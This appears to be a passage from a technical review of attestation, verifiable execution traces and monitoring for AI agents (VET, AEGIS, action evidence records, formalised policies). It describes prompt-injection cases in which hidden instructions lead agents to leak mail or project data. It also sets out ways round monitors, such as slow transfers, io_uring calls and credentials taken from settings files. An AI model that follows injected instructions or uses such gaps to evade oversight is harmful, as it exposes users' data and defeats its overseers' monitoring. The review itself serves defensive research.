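Both prototypes replace trust in the developer with trust in AWS. In a Nitro Enclave, AWS's Nitro Hypervisor measures the code and generates the attestation document, and AWS also owns the machine and the building. A user who checks the signature relies on AWS to measure honestly, protect the signing keys and keep intruders out.

AWS distinguishes two purposes of such hardware: protecting customers from the cloud company, and protecting parts of a customer's own system from each other. Proof-of-Guardrail depends mainly on the second, because the developer rents the machine from AWS and the enclave has to stop the developer from altering the wrapper. Trusting AWS is reasonable here because it has little reason to help a developer fake a safety filter, but that reasoning wouldn't apply if the agent belonged to Amazon.

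AWS offers assurances about its own conduct that users can't easily test. Its *Isolate data from your own operators* states that no AWS employee or system has any way to log in to Nitro host machines or read customers' memory. *Nitro System security in context* describes guards, video surveillance, repeated two-factor authentication and routine audits of who enters AWS data centres. AWS also cites outside certifications.

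Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several kinds of TEE to depend less on any one company. A user could then accept the result if she trusts any one of them. But every TEE would hold a copy of the weights and the test data, so a break in any one of them would expose both. Proof-of-Guardrail could use the same approach to show that the code is genuine, with the same risk to the agent's privacy. Repeating the agent's runs would also be awkward in practice, because a language model samples its answers, so they would often differ between runs.

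In principle, cryptography could remove the need to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing the model or the input, and anyone can verify it without repeating the computation. Bicakci considers this a stronger guarantee, but generating these proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters still takes far too much computation for routine use.

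### When the operator owns the machine

Researchers with physical access to servers have undermined attestation on current Intel and AMD processors. Neither company regards this as a failure of its product. AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (October 2025) that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP, its technology for protecting whole virtual machines, and that it planned no fix. On the same day, Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers such attacks out of scope. Intel says it explained in 2021 that its memory encryption gives only limited protection against someone with physical access.

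AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that required physical access as outside the company's threat model, but AMD still released updates as an extra layer of defence. Users can't count on AMD doing the same for the next such flaw.

These limits conflict with some of researchers' assumptions. Schnabl and colleagues intend their design to withstand physical attackers, among others, and rely on memory encryption to keep them out. They built their prototype on Nitro, which the Intel and AMD statements don't cover, but they also present Intel's and AMD's technologies as alternatives, and neither vendor promises the protection the design requires.

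How much this matters depends on who can touch the machine:

| Where the agent runs | Who signs the attestation | Who has physical access |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro Enclave in an AWS data centre | AWS | AWS |
| Intel or AMD server at a cloud company | Intel or AMD | The cloud company |
| Intel or AMD server in the developer's office | Intel or AMD | The developer |

Proof-of-Guardrail is meant for users who don't trust the developer. In the last row, the developer has the access that Intel and AMD exclude from their guarantees. An attestation from such a machine would still catch a developer who installed the wrong version of the filter by mistake, and it makes cheating harder. But it can't show that the developer was unable to cheat, which is the assurance a user with $20,000 at stake would want.

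Ordinary attestation doesn't help the user tell the rows apart, because a report from an Intel or AMD chip shows that the chip is genuine but not whose building it is in. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that today's TEEs for virtual machines require implicit trust in the cloud provider, although nothing in the attestation report ties the machine to that provider. Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the platform is physically protected, and suggests that owners show which machines they control.

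In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, Intel engineers Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) propose a standard format for a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026) presents a similar scheme that also covers AMD and Arm processors. In this scheme, an organisation reads each of its chips' unique identifiers from evidence signed by the manufacturer and issues a certificate for it. A user verifies the attestation in the normal way, then checks that its identifier matches the one in the organisation's certificate. An attestation from another machine would fail this check because its identifier would be different.

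This extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware, so the delay is no obstacle. Keeping the certificates up to date could be harder. When an organisation sells a server, the new owner has physical access to a chip that still has a certificate in the old owner's name. Sakurai's scheme includes a list of revoked certificates for this reason. The Intel draft relies on expiry dates instead and recommends short lifetimes, but Intel's tool defaults to five years.

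An ownership certificate identifies whose physical security the user is relying on, but it doesn't make the machine safe. Bronk and colleagues let whoever checks the attestation decide which owners are acceptable, and under Sakurai's scheme any organisation can certify its own machines. The developer of the investment bot could therefore produce a valid certificate for the server in the office, truthfully naming itself as the owner. A user who didn't trust the developer's word about the filter should reject the certificate.

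## Attested records of what an agent did

Suppose the owner of the email assistant trusts the server, its chip and the people who guard the building. On Monday the assistant reads four messages and writes a summary. On Tuesday one of the four messages contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant forwards the other three to a stranger. Both runs have the same launch measurement, because they differ only in text that arrived after launch.

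This gap is wider for agents than for most software, because an agent's behaviour depends less on its framework's code than on its standing instructions, the model's replies and the tools' results. A developer could add the instructions and the model's weights to the measurement, but not emails written after the measurement is taken. The signed document that Jin and colleagues designed goes slightly further by including a hash of one question and its answer, but it does not list the tool calls in between.

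### From program paths to agent actions

Security researchers faced a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. *HPCCFA* (2026) explains that static attestation reports a program's state at launch. An attacker who exploits a bug later can make the unmodified program misbehave. In return-oriented programming, for instance, the attacker corrupts the addresses that determine which code the processor runs next, so that it runs fragments of the program's own code in a new sequence. The program's measurement stays the same because its code has not changed.

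Runtime attestation reports on a program while it runs. *C-FLAT* (2016) developed an early form for embedded devices called control-flow attestation, which reports the path execution took through the code. A verifier who knows the legitimate paths can recognise an illegitimate one. *ReCFA* (2021) uses "runtime attestation" more broadly, to mean measuring a program's runtime states and the properties of its inputs, outputs and behaviour.

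Control-flow attestation would not have caught Tuesday's leak, because the framework follows the same path to send a message whether the owner or a stranger asked for it. To tell the two requests apart, a verifier needs a record of the prompts, replies and tool calls. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still lists this kind of attestation as a gap, and describes adapting TEEs to models that need a lot of memory and stream random output as a significant engineering challenge.

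### Checking an agent without trusting its host

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) focuses on agents that manage other people's money or settle their disputes. The host, meaning whoever runs the agent's machine, can replace the model, alter its prompts or write its answers by hand. The researchers cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

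The long-term aim of VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) is "host-independent autonomy", in which anyone can authenticate everything the agent is seen to do, and the host cannot covertly influence its decisions. VET achieves only part of this, by letting an observer check that a given output came from the agent as declared.

VET treats an agent as a core, which is the language model, and a set of tools. At step *j* the core produces some text *y*⁽ʲ⁾ and a set *T*⁽ʲ⁾ of tool calls, each recorded with its input and result. The trace is

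τ = ((*y*⁽⁰⁾, *T*⁽⁰⁾), (*y*⁽¹⁾, *T*⁽¹⁾), …, (*y*⁽ⁿ⁾, *T*⁽ⁿ⁾))

and an output is authentic if it appears in a valid trace of the declared agent. The declaration is an Agent Identity Document, which lists the core and every tool and specifies how to verify each one. The hash of this document serves as the agent's identity, so an agent with a different model or an extra tool is a different agent.

The observer checks the proof for each component and then checks that the pieces fit together into one consistent transcript. Components can use different kinds of proof:

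| Kind of proof | How it works | Best suited to | Estimated running time, relative to no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local TEE | The component runs inside a TEE | Models and tools on the host's own machine | 1–1.3× |
| TEE proxy | A TEE relays requests to an outside service and signs the exchange | Public data | About 1× |
| Web Proof | A notary takes part in the encrypted connection | Outside services, when the exchange contains secrets | 2–5× |
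| Cryptographic proof | Mathematics shows that the computation was correct | Very small models and tools | 100–10,000× |
| Consensus | Several parties repeat the computation and compare results | Small deterministic programs | One run per party |
| Optimistic re-execution | The result stands unless someone challenges it | Deterministic programs | About 1× at best |

Grigor and colleagues prove that if each component's proof resists a certain class of attackers, the whole trace resists any attacker who belongs to all of those classes. The trace is therefore only as secure as its least secure proof. For example, an attacker who can forge the proof for a price feed can give the model false prices, and a valid proof of the model's reply won't reveal this.

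### Proofs about web connections

Most agents reach their model through a company's API. An ordinary record of the messages proves nothing to a third party. The company's server proves its identity when the connection opens, but after that both ends protect their messages with the same secret keys, so a host that holds those keys could write a fake reply indistinguishable from a real one.

TLSNotary, the system that VET uses for its Web Proofs, keeps the host from holding the complete keys during the conversation. It relies on secure multi-party computation, a technique for computing a joint result without any party revealing its own input. Kalka and Kirejczyk (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol*, explain that it needs no changes to the server and no permission from it. In VET it works like this:

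1. The host and an independent notary open the connection together, and neither can complete it alone.
2. The host sends the prompt and receives the reply. The notary helps with the encryption but can't read the text.
3. The notary signs a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of the conversation.
4. The host reveals the parts that an observer needs and hides others, such as its password for the API.
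5. The observer checks those parts against the notary's signature and the server's identity. She also checks that the functions named in the Agent Identity Document built the request and extracted the answer.

Without the last check, the host could hold a genuine conversation with the model in which it told the model what to answer.

The notary has to be honest, because a dishonest one could help the host forge a conversation. Running the notary in a TEE reduces this risk, and added only 12% to the total time in a test of 32 messages. The observer also has to trust the company that runs the model, because a Web Proof can show that a reply came from Anthropic's server, for example, but not which weights produced it.

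Grigor and colleagues measured the delay with short messages, each a 500-byte request and a reply of about a kilobyte:

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
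| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

First messages sent with a Web Proof took less than three times as long as direct calls, which matches the typical slowdown given in the paper's abstract. By the 32nd message, four of the five models took more than three times as long, and Ministral 3B took almost eight times as long. The slowdown grows because each request resends the whole conversation so far, and the time a Web Proof adds depends on the amount of text rather than the size of the model.

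The researchers removed one source of delay by preparing new connections while the model was still answering. They also suggest summarising older messages to shorten the text. Summarising may not be enough for every agent, because their notary could handle only 64 kilobytes in each direction per connection, and a coding agent that sends whole files would soon exceed that. Cryptographic proofs are much slower. One system takes about 15 seconds to prove a single output of a network with 61,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a language model.

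### VeriTrade

To test VET in use, Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, an agent that trades cryptocurrency on an exchange called CoW Swap. It gets prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket, a prediction market. Both are public, so a TEE proxy is enough. VeriTrade uses Web Proofs for its decisions, which come from Claude Haiku 4.5, because that connection carries the host's API key and perhaps a private prompt. The agent supplies a trace with each decision.

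A decision took 5.8 seconds on average over 20 runs. Using a TEE proxy for the model as well would have cut this to 4.2 seconds. For an agent that trades periodically, neither delay matters much.

An investor who checks the trace learns that the model gave this answer to this prompt, and that the prices in the prompt came from CoinGecko. But the host can still choose which answers to publish. Suppose the host owns a coin, and the model recommends buying it in one run out of ten. If the host runs the agent 20 times, the chance of getting at least one such recommendation is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The runs would take less than two minutes, and the host could publish only a recommendation to buy, with a valid proof.

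Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can select, delay and replay outputs. They propose adding timestamps or public random numbers to stop replays. Selection is harder to prevent because the host would have to commit to using a run before seeing its result, for example by announcing that only the first run after noon each day counts. Observers would also need a way to tell which run was first.

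### Watching agents on a shared supercomputer

AEGIS trusts the operator of the machine and distrusts the agent, the reverse of VET. Li, Niu and colleagues designed it for research computing centres, where many users share machines and file storage (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026). An agent there acts with its user's credentials, so it can open the files of every project the user belongs to. A hidden instruction in a data file might lead the agent to copy another project's data into a prompt and send it to its model provider over an encrypted connection that the centre allows.

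AEGIS begins with a profile of what the agent's job requires. For a genomics job, the profile might allow one project folder, one model provider, a list of tools and a maximum amount of outgoing data. It can also limit running time and memory, and specify whether the agent may share data with others. The user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model infer it from a description of the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, the centre's scheduling software, so that an attacker can't substitute a looser one.

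While the job runs, a small program in the operating system's kernel monitors six system calls, which are requests software makes to the kernel: opening files, reading, writing, connecting to a network address, sending data and starting another program. Once a second, a collector on the machine signs a bundle of evidence containing the access log, the amounts of data moved and a hash of the process's state, and sends it to a central verifier. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile and grades any violation. The response ranges from slowing the job down to ending it and revoking its credentials.

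This is attestation in a looser sense than in the previous section. Li and colleagues use ordinary software to sign the evidence and describe no TEE or security chip. They assume that the kernel, the collector and the scheduler are sound. The signatures may satisfy the centre's own staff, but they give little assurance to an outsider who doubts the centre.

The central verifier can detect patterns that a monitor for a single agent would miss. Suppose one agent copies sensitive data into a shared folder, and a second agent, working for another user, reads the copy and sends it to its own model provider. Each agent's actions may look harmless on their own. AEGIS keeps a graph of which agent touched which file, and raises an alert if one agent writes to a location and another reads from it within a set period. An attacker could avoid this rule by waiting longer, and extending the period to catch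 slower transfers would also flag more innocent sharing.

### How well AEGIS worked

Li and colleagues tested four attacks on a real machine, three times each. In three of them, the attacker hid instructions in a shared data file, a temporary folder used by several jobs, or the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, the attacker had two agents cooperate. AEGIS detected every attack, typically after half a second. The delay mostly reflects the test's timing, because the attacks began halfway through a one-second reporting interval.

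The agents sent between 50 and 519 bytes before detection, which was probably nearly all of the data they were trying to send. In a simulated version of the same attacks, the full payloads were only 68, 50, 519 and 521 bytes. A password fits easily into 50 bytes, and an agent could send about 60 megabytes in half a second over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The researchers say that AEGIS contains attacks rather than preventing their first step.

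The simulation also tested AEGIS with parts removed one at a time. AEGIS missed one of the four attacks when it lacked limits on data volume, detection of sensitive files, tracking between agents or a list of known attack phrases. With a policy that checked only file paths, it missed all four. The list of attack phrases is off by default, so in this simulation the default configuration would have missed the compromised tool.

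AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total. That is too few actions to estimate its false-alarm rate precisely. If actions are independent, a rate of almost 7% per action would still produce no false alarms one time in twenty.

AEGIS added little overhead. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time at the default interval. Programs that only opened files took 24% longer, but few real jobs do only that. In simulations with mixed workloads, the overhead rose from 1.1% with 10 agents to 4.0% with 500. Li and colleagues have not tested AEGIS on a cluster of thousands of machines, and they doubt that a single central verifier would scale to that size.

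### Tying action records to attested hardware

A payment service that deals with somebody else's agent can't install a program in that agent's kernel, so it needs evidence in a form that unrelated parties can exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published a general architecture for attestation called RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures) as RFC 9334. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) proposes extending RATS to agents' actions.

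RATS separates three roles. An attester produces evidence about its own state. A verifier compares the evidence with known good measurements and statements from the hardware's manufacturer. A relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. For an agent that makes payments, the agent's server would be the attester, an independent organisation could be the verifier, and the payment service could be the relying party.

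To this Sokolov adds an "action evidence package", a signed record of each action. His Internet-Draft, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (2026), gives the example of a person who allows an agent to pay one supplier up to a fixed amount before a certain date:

| Field | What it contains for this payment |
|---|---|
| Action identifier | A label that helps to detect duplicates |
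| Authority | A hash of the person's mandate |
| Action | A hash of the payment instruction at the point where it can take effect |
| Outcome | A hash of the payment service's response |
| Previous record (optional) | A hash that links this record to the one before |
| Platform evidence | A hash of the attestation for the machine |

The agent's own software writes and signs this record, so alone it is only a self-report. Sokolov links it to the hardware with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements in registers. When the machine loads a component, it updates a register *R*:

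*R*ₙₑₓₜ = Hash(*R*, measurement of the component)

The final value therefore depends on every component loaded and the order in which they were loaded. On request, the TPM signs its registers together with a short piece of data from the caller. For this data, Sokolov uses the hash of the outcome combined with a nonce from the verifier. Nobody can then attach a different outcome to the signed statement or pass off an old statement as new.

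But the TPM signs whatever hash the software gives it. If the approved software records "payment sent" when the payment failed, the false record gets a valid signature. The draft acknowledges that the scheme does not independently observe the actions it records.

Much less has been built than proposed. The setup in Sokolov's first experiment accepted a good record, detected a changed model measurement, and rejected a replayed statement and a forged outcome. It used a software imitation of a TPM, a minimal substitute for a verifier, an invented action record and a made-up value for the model's measurement. A second run, described in the draft, used an existing open-source verifier, which approved the good state and detected a changed measurement and a corrupted statement. That run did not test replays or forged outcomes, so the link between the record and the machine has passed a test only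 in the first, simpler experiment.

The draft of 31 August 2026 lists the record's fields but does not settle their final encoding, how to protect them or how a verifier should judge them. Sokolov submitted it as an individual, so it is not an IETF standard, and he asks the relevant working group whether existing mechanisms already meet the need. A related Internet-Draft, *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), defines statements about a model's parameters, its training data and its rules for accessing data. These statements describe how an agent was built and configured, so they would be the same for the assistant's Monday and Tuesday runs.

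### What an authentic trace leaves open

Suppose the email assistant's owner has a genuine record of every tool call in Tuesday's run:

```
list_messages(today)                        4 message numbers
read_message(1) ... read_message(4)         4 texts
send_message(to: outsider, body: 3 texts)   accepted
final answer                                a summary
```

This proves that the events took place at the points where the system recorded them. She knows that the framework received a request to send the message and that it recorded the reply as "accepted". Whether she can trust that the mail server gave that reply depends on who signed that line. *Notarized Agents* (2026) reviews several projects that issue signed receipts for agents' actions, and finds that designs such as Agent Receipts keep the signing key on the operator's side. An operator who holds the key can sign a false receipt.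 The paper proposes that the receiver attest the receipts instead. The mail server would then sign for the message it accepted, and the operator could not forge that signature.

She also can't conclude that nothing else happened. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, argue that a trace is complete if only one component holds the credentials needed to act and that component records everything it does. If the mail password is stored only in the component that writes the trace, every message sent from her account must appear in the trace. But if the assistant can run shell commands and find the password in a settings file, it can send mail without leaving an entry. Moon and Varshney's proof about PocketFlow needed the same kind of assumption.

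AEGIS has a similar gap at a lower level. It watches six system calls, but Linux offers other ways to do what those calls do. One of them, io_uring, lets a program queue file and network operations without making a separate call for each. Li and colleagues do not list it among the calls they watch, so an agent that used it might read a file without adding to the log.

Someone can also remove entries later. If each record contains the hash of the one before, changing an old record breaks the chain. But deleting the most recent records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, and an operator can keep two chains and show them to different people. Sokolov's draft warns about both. The usual defence is to regularly publish the latest hash somewhere the operator can't alter it.

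Even a complete trace doesn't show that the agent was allowed to send the message. The owner might have asked it to forward those three messages to her accountant, and the same four lines would then record the agent doing what she asked. To judge the trace, she has to check it against a rule and a record of her request, which is the kind of check that Agent-C and MonPoly perform. Sokolov therefore keeps the attestation and authorisation results separate, so an action can be unauthorised even though the machine passed attestation.

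The trace also can't show why the model asked to send the message. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that a TEE will faithfully run an agent whose reasoning an attacker has hijacked, and an audit trail will accurately record what it does. Including the model's chain of thought in the trace would prove that the model produced that text, but not that the text describes why it acted.

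The owner could investigate the cause by experiment. The trace contains the full prompt, so she could send it to the model 100 times unchanged and 100 times with the suspicious email removed. If the model asked to forward the messages in 60 of the first set and none of the second, she would have good evidence that the email was responsible. She would need the same version of the model, however, and a company that serves its model over the internet may have replaced it by then.

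## Turning requirements into formal rules

Software can check a plan, a tool call or a trace only against a rule it can evaluate, but most rules start as sentences written for people. Suppose a company lets an agent read its shared drive, send mail and change who can open a file. A manager tells the agent not to share confidential files with outsiders. Her staff would understand this well enough to follow it, but before a checker can enforce it, someone has to define "confidential", "sharing" and "outsider", and decide where the software should look up each fact.

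### One sentence, many decisions

As a formula, the rule might be

□ ∀*f* ∀*r* (share(*f*, *r*) ∧ confidential(*f*) → ¬outsider(*r*))

In words, whenever the agent shares a confidential file *f* with a recipient *r*, that recipient must not be an outsider. Each term still needs a definition:

| Term | A definition software can use | Where it reads the fact | What the definition misses |
|---|---|---|---|
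| confidential | The file has the label "Confidential" | The file's properties on the shared drive | A secret contract that nobody labelled |
| share | The agent attaches the file to an email or gives an account access to it | The arguments of those two tool calls | A paragraph pasted into a message |
| outsider | The address is not in the staff directory | The directory | A mailing list with members from other companies |

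Labels are easy to read, but people forget to add them, so the company has to choose a default for files without one. Treating them as confidential would block a lot of ordinary work, while treating them as public would let the agent send the unlabelled contract outside the company. A language model could classify files by their contents, but the rule would then depend on a judgment that nobody can prove correct. The manager also has to decide whether text derived from a confidential file, such as a summary of the contract, is confidential too. If it is, the checker needs to track taint, which can cause false alarms.

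Sharing takes more forms than the two in the table. A link that anyone can open has no particular recipient, so share(*f*, *r*) can't describe it. When an agent reads a file, its framework often sends the text to an outside company that hosts the language model. Taken literally, the manager's rule would forbid such an agent from opening any confidential file, so she has to make an exception for that company. She probably needs another for the firm's outside lawyer, who isn't in the staff directory but has to see the contracts.

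The formula also applies only at the moment of sharing. Suppose the agent gives a client access to an unlabelled file on Monday, and on Tuesday someone labels the file confidential. The agent has obeyed the rule, yet an outsider can now read a confidential file. The manager might prefer a rule about access:

□ ∀*f* ∀*r* (can_read(*r*, *f*) ∧ confidential(*f*) → ¬outsider(*r*))

The company breaks this rule on Tuesday even though the agent does nothing that day, so blocking the agent's tool calls is not enough to enforce it. Other software would have to withdraw the client's access when the label changes.

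Choosing between these versions takes knowledge of the business more than skill in logic. It is easy to leave something out, even in a small example. The first version of Meijer's file-deletion rule did not mention the files that were supposed to stay.

### Valid syntax and correct meaning

Once the manager has made her choices, a language model could write the formula for her. If it leaves out a bracket, a parser rejects the result at once. But it might also write this:

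□ ∀*f* ∀*r* (share(*f*, *r*) ∧ outsider(*r*) → confidential(*f*))

This formula is syntactically valid, so a checker would accept it like the first one. But it requires that outsiders receive *only* confidential files. An agent that mails the secret contract to a competitor satisfies the formula, so the checker reports no violation.

A formula is semantically correct if it is true in exactly the cases where the manager would agree that the agent had followed her rule. Software can check the formula's syntax without knowing what she wanted, but to check its meaning, it has to compare the formula with a correct answer. A company that already had that answer would not need to translate the rule.

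In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues at J.P. Morgan (2025) used language models to translate plans and requirements from English into input for the model checker NuSMV. Each fact about an object becomes a yes-or-no variable, and a variable called `stage` keeps the actions in order. An action changes the facts only if its preconditions are true. The requirement becomes **F** goal, which means that the plan eventually reaches its goal. NuSMV then checks whether the plan is valid. For comparison, the researchers also asked the language models to assess the plans directly, without translating them.

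| Method | Unusable output | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, translation and NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5, translation and NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 0% | 99.6% |

The paper's headline score for GPT-5 is an F1 of 96.3%. F1 combines precision (the share of plans judged valid that were valid) and recall (the share of valid plans that the method recognised). The score, like the accuracy figures, excludes unusable output. If we count that output as wrong, GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV falls to about 89%. Asking GPT-5 directly gave better results in a third of the time.

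Ramani and colleagues reply that a direct verdict has no formal guarantee. That is true, but NuSMV's guarantee covers only the translated plan. A correct verdict doesn't show that the translation was correct, since a faulty translation can still produce the right yes-or-no answer. The researchers found cases in which GPT-5's translation passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan, but they did not measure how common this was. An engineer can at least read the translation and find the mistake, which a bare verdict doesn't allow.

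### Where "24.8 to 34.2%" comes from

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole field. Their main evidence is that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) were semantically correct. PDDL is a standard notation for planning problems. A domain file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file gives the starting situation and the goal. A conventional planning program then uses both files to look for a plan.

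The review takes the figures from Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, a benchmark published in July 2024. It contains 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and correct problem files from three simple domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. The hard part of building it was deciding when two different files mean the same thing. Suppose two blocks, b1 and b2, are on a table, and the request is to put b1 on b2. A model could write several goals:

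| Goal in the problem file | Parses | A plan exists | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 is on b2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| b1 is on b2, b2 is on the table, nothing is on b1, the arm is empty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| b2 is on b1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| b1 is on b2 and b2 is on b1 | Yes | No | No |

The first two goals are equivalent because the extra facts in the second follow from the first. Planetarium's algorithm adds to each goal every fact that must be true whenever that goal is reached. It then turns each problem into a graph of objects and facts, and checks whether the two graphs match apart from the objects' names.

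Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. The 34.2% score came from Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the benchmark's training data. The review's range is therefore based on two scores, both from 2024 models. Some errors were also rather superficial. Models often declared a type for each object although the domain had no types, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

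### Newer models

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on samples of about 60 Planetarium problems. Each model wrote a problem file and could then repair it up to twice, using feedback from a parser, a planner and a language model acting as critic. In some runs, the prompt included one worked example.

| Semantically correct | First draft, no example | After repair, no example | After repair, one example |
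|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.3% | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models did well even on their first drafts, so repair explains little of the improvement. GPT-4.1 mini's low scores suggest that the problems weren't unusually easy. However, Planetarium has been public since 2024, so it may have been in the newer models' training data. The samples are also so small that a model with a 5% error rate would still get 60 out of 60 about one time in twenty. Even so, the range of 24.8% to 34.2% is not a reliable description of current models.

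Problems with durations and quantities are harder to assess. Rosa and colleagues tried 60 of them, and nearly all of the newer models' files passed the pipeline's own checks, but only 7–13% of GPT-5.5's files and 22–25% of Opus 4.7's exactly matched the reference file, apart from names. Some of the rest may be correct, because exact matching also rejects correct files. On Planetarium, all 60 files that Opus 4.7 wrote without a worked example had the right meaning, but only 77% matched exactly. The researchers had no test of meaning for problems with durations and quantities, so the true error rate is unknown. This matters for agents because their rules often contain a refund limit or a deadline.

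In actual use there is no reference file, and the pipeline relies on its critic to detect errors in meaning. Rosa and colleagues judged 24 outputs themselves, and the critic's verdicts matched theirs on 13. The critic accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini as the critic, so a stronger model might do better.

Informal language may be less of an obstacle than expected. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) asked six models to translate goals that video game testers had written in their own words. Every model translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Some failures came from ambiguous wording, and others from goals that the game's planning domain could not fully express. If the same rates applied to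 a company with 50 rules, we would expect two to four of them to be wrong, and they would look no different from the correct ones.

All of these tests leave out an important part of the manager's task, which is defining the terms. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that Planetarium assumes a fixed domain, so the model only has to use the vocabulary it receives, as if it had been given finished definitions of "confidential", "share" and "outsider". *PDDLCoder* introduces a benchmark that requires the model to work out the predicates, preconditions and effects, then tests the resulting plan in a simulated environment. The simulation can check physical outcomes, such as whether a block has fallen off a tower, but not what a company means by its terms, such as whether "outsider" includes its lawyer.

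### How strong the review's evidence is

Dantas and colleagues had warned that their figure might not last. They graded the evidence for nine main claims using GRADE, a scheme from medicine. In their version, each claim starts at "High" and drops one level for each of four weaknesses: flawed studies, conflicting results, artificial or narrow tasks, and too little data. Two claims ended at "Moderate" and seven at "Very Low", the lowest grade, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The PDDL claim and the verifier tax were both among the seven. Even these grades are generous, because GRADE's own guidelines start observational evidence at "Low".

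One of the two "Moderate" claims is that models produce syntactically valid translations into temporal logic more than 90% of the time. The better-supported finding is therefore about syntactic validity, the property that matters less for safety.

The 38 studies came from a search of six databases between 20 and 29 May 2026, using eight search phrases. The search returned 71 separate records. A single reviewer excluded 24 after reading their titles and abstracts, and nine more after reading the full text. In September, three of the review's authors repeated the search and screened the 37 records it returned. They agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but found gaps in the original search. All three judged 11 papers relevant that were not among the 38, and ten of those had been available before the first search began. One of the ten described a complete system for planning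 with PDDL. The repeated search found only 13 of the original 38.

The review discloses the missing papers but does not include them in its analysis. Its conclusion that no system gives formally grounded guarantees for a whole task therefore rests on an incomplete set of studies. The missing papers may not overturn that conclusion, but a reader can't tell from the review.

### Letting people correct a rule

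Better translation helps only if the original sentence was clear, so some tools prompt the user to clarify ambiguous requirements. Dantas and colleagues describe one such tool, NL2Spec, which uses a language model to do this. Other tools break a long requirement into simpler parts and translate those. Both approaches reduce errors but don't eliminate them. CaMeLoT's typed obligations also help by limiting the kinds of rule a model can propose.

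A constraint solver could make such questions more concrete by searching for a case that one candidate formula allows and the other forbids. For the two versions of the manager's rule, it might find "the agent sends a confidential contract to a competitor". Without reading any logic, she can say that the agent must not do this, and her answer eliminates the reversed formula. However, this method finds only differences between the candidates, so if both ignore public links, it will not reveal the omission.

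### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The same problem appears on a much larger scale in a dispute about AI safety as a whole. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. To produce one, engineers need three things:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
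- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the file-sharing agent, the world model would describe the files, their labels, who can open them and what each tool changes. The manager's formula would be the specification, and a model checker could be the verifier.

The world model is the most controversial part. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he doubts that any software could get accurate enough data about starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly points out in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that scientists don't know what much of our genetic material does. A proof that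 a molecule is harmless would need that knowledge. Social harm is at least as difficult to model, because the damage from a leaked file depends on who reads it and what they do next.

Engineers can train a world model on data instead of writing it by hand. But in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions do not make a learned model safe to rely on. Errors can enter through the observations, the model's memory or its predictions, and lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned models that engineers can analyse formally and whose error is measured.

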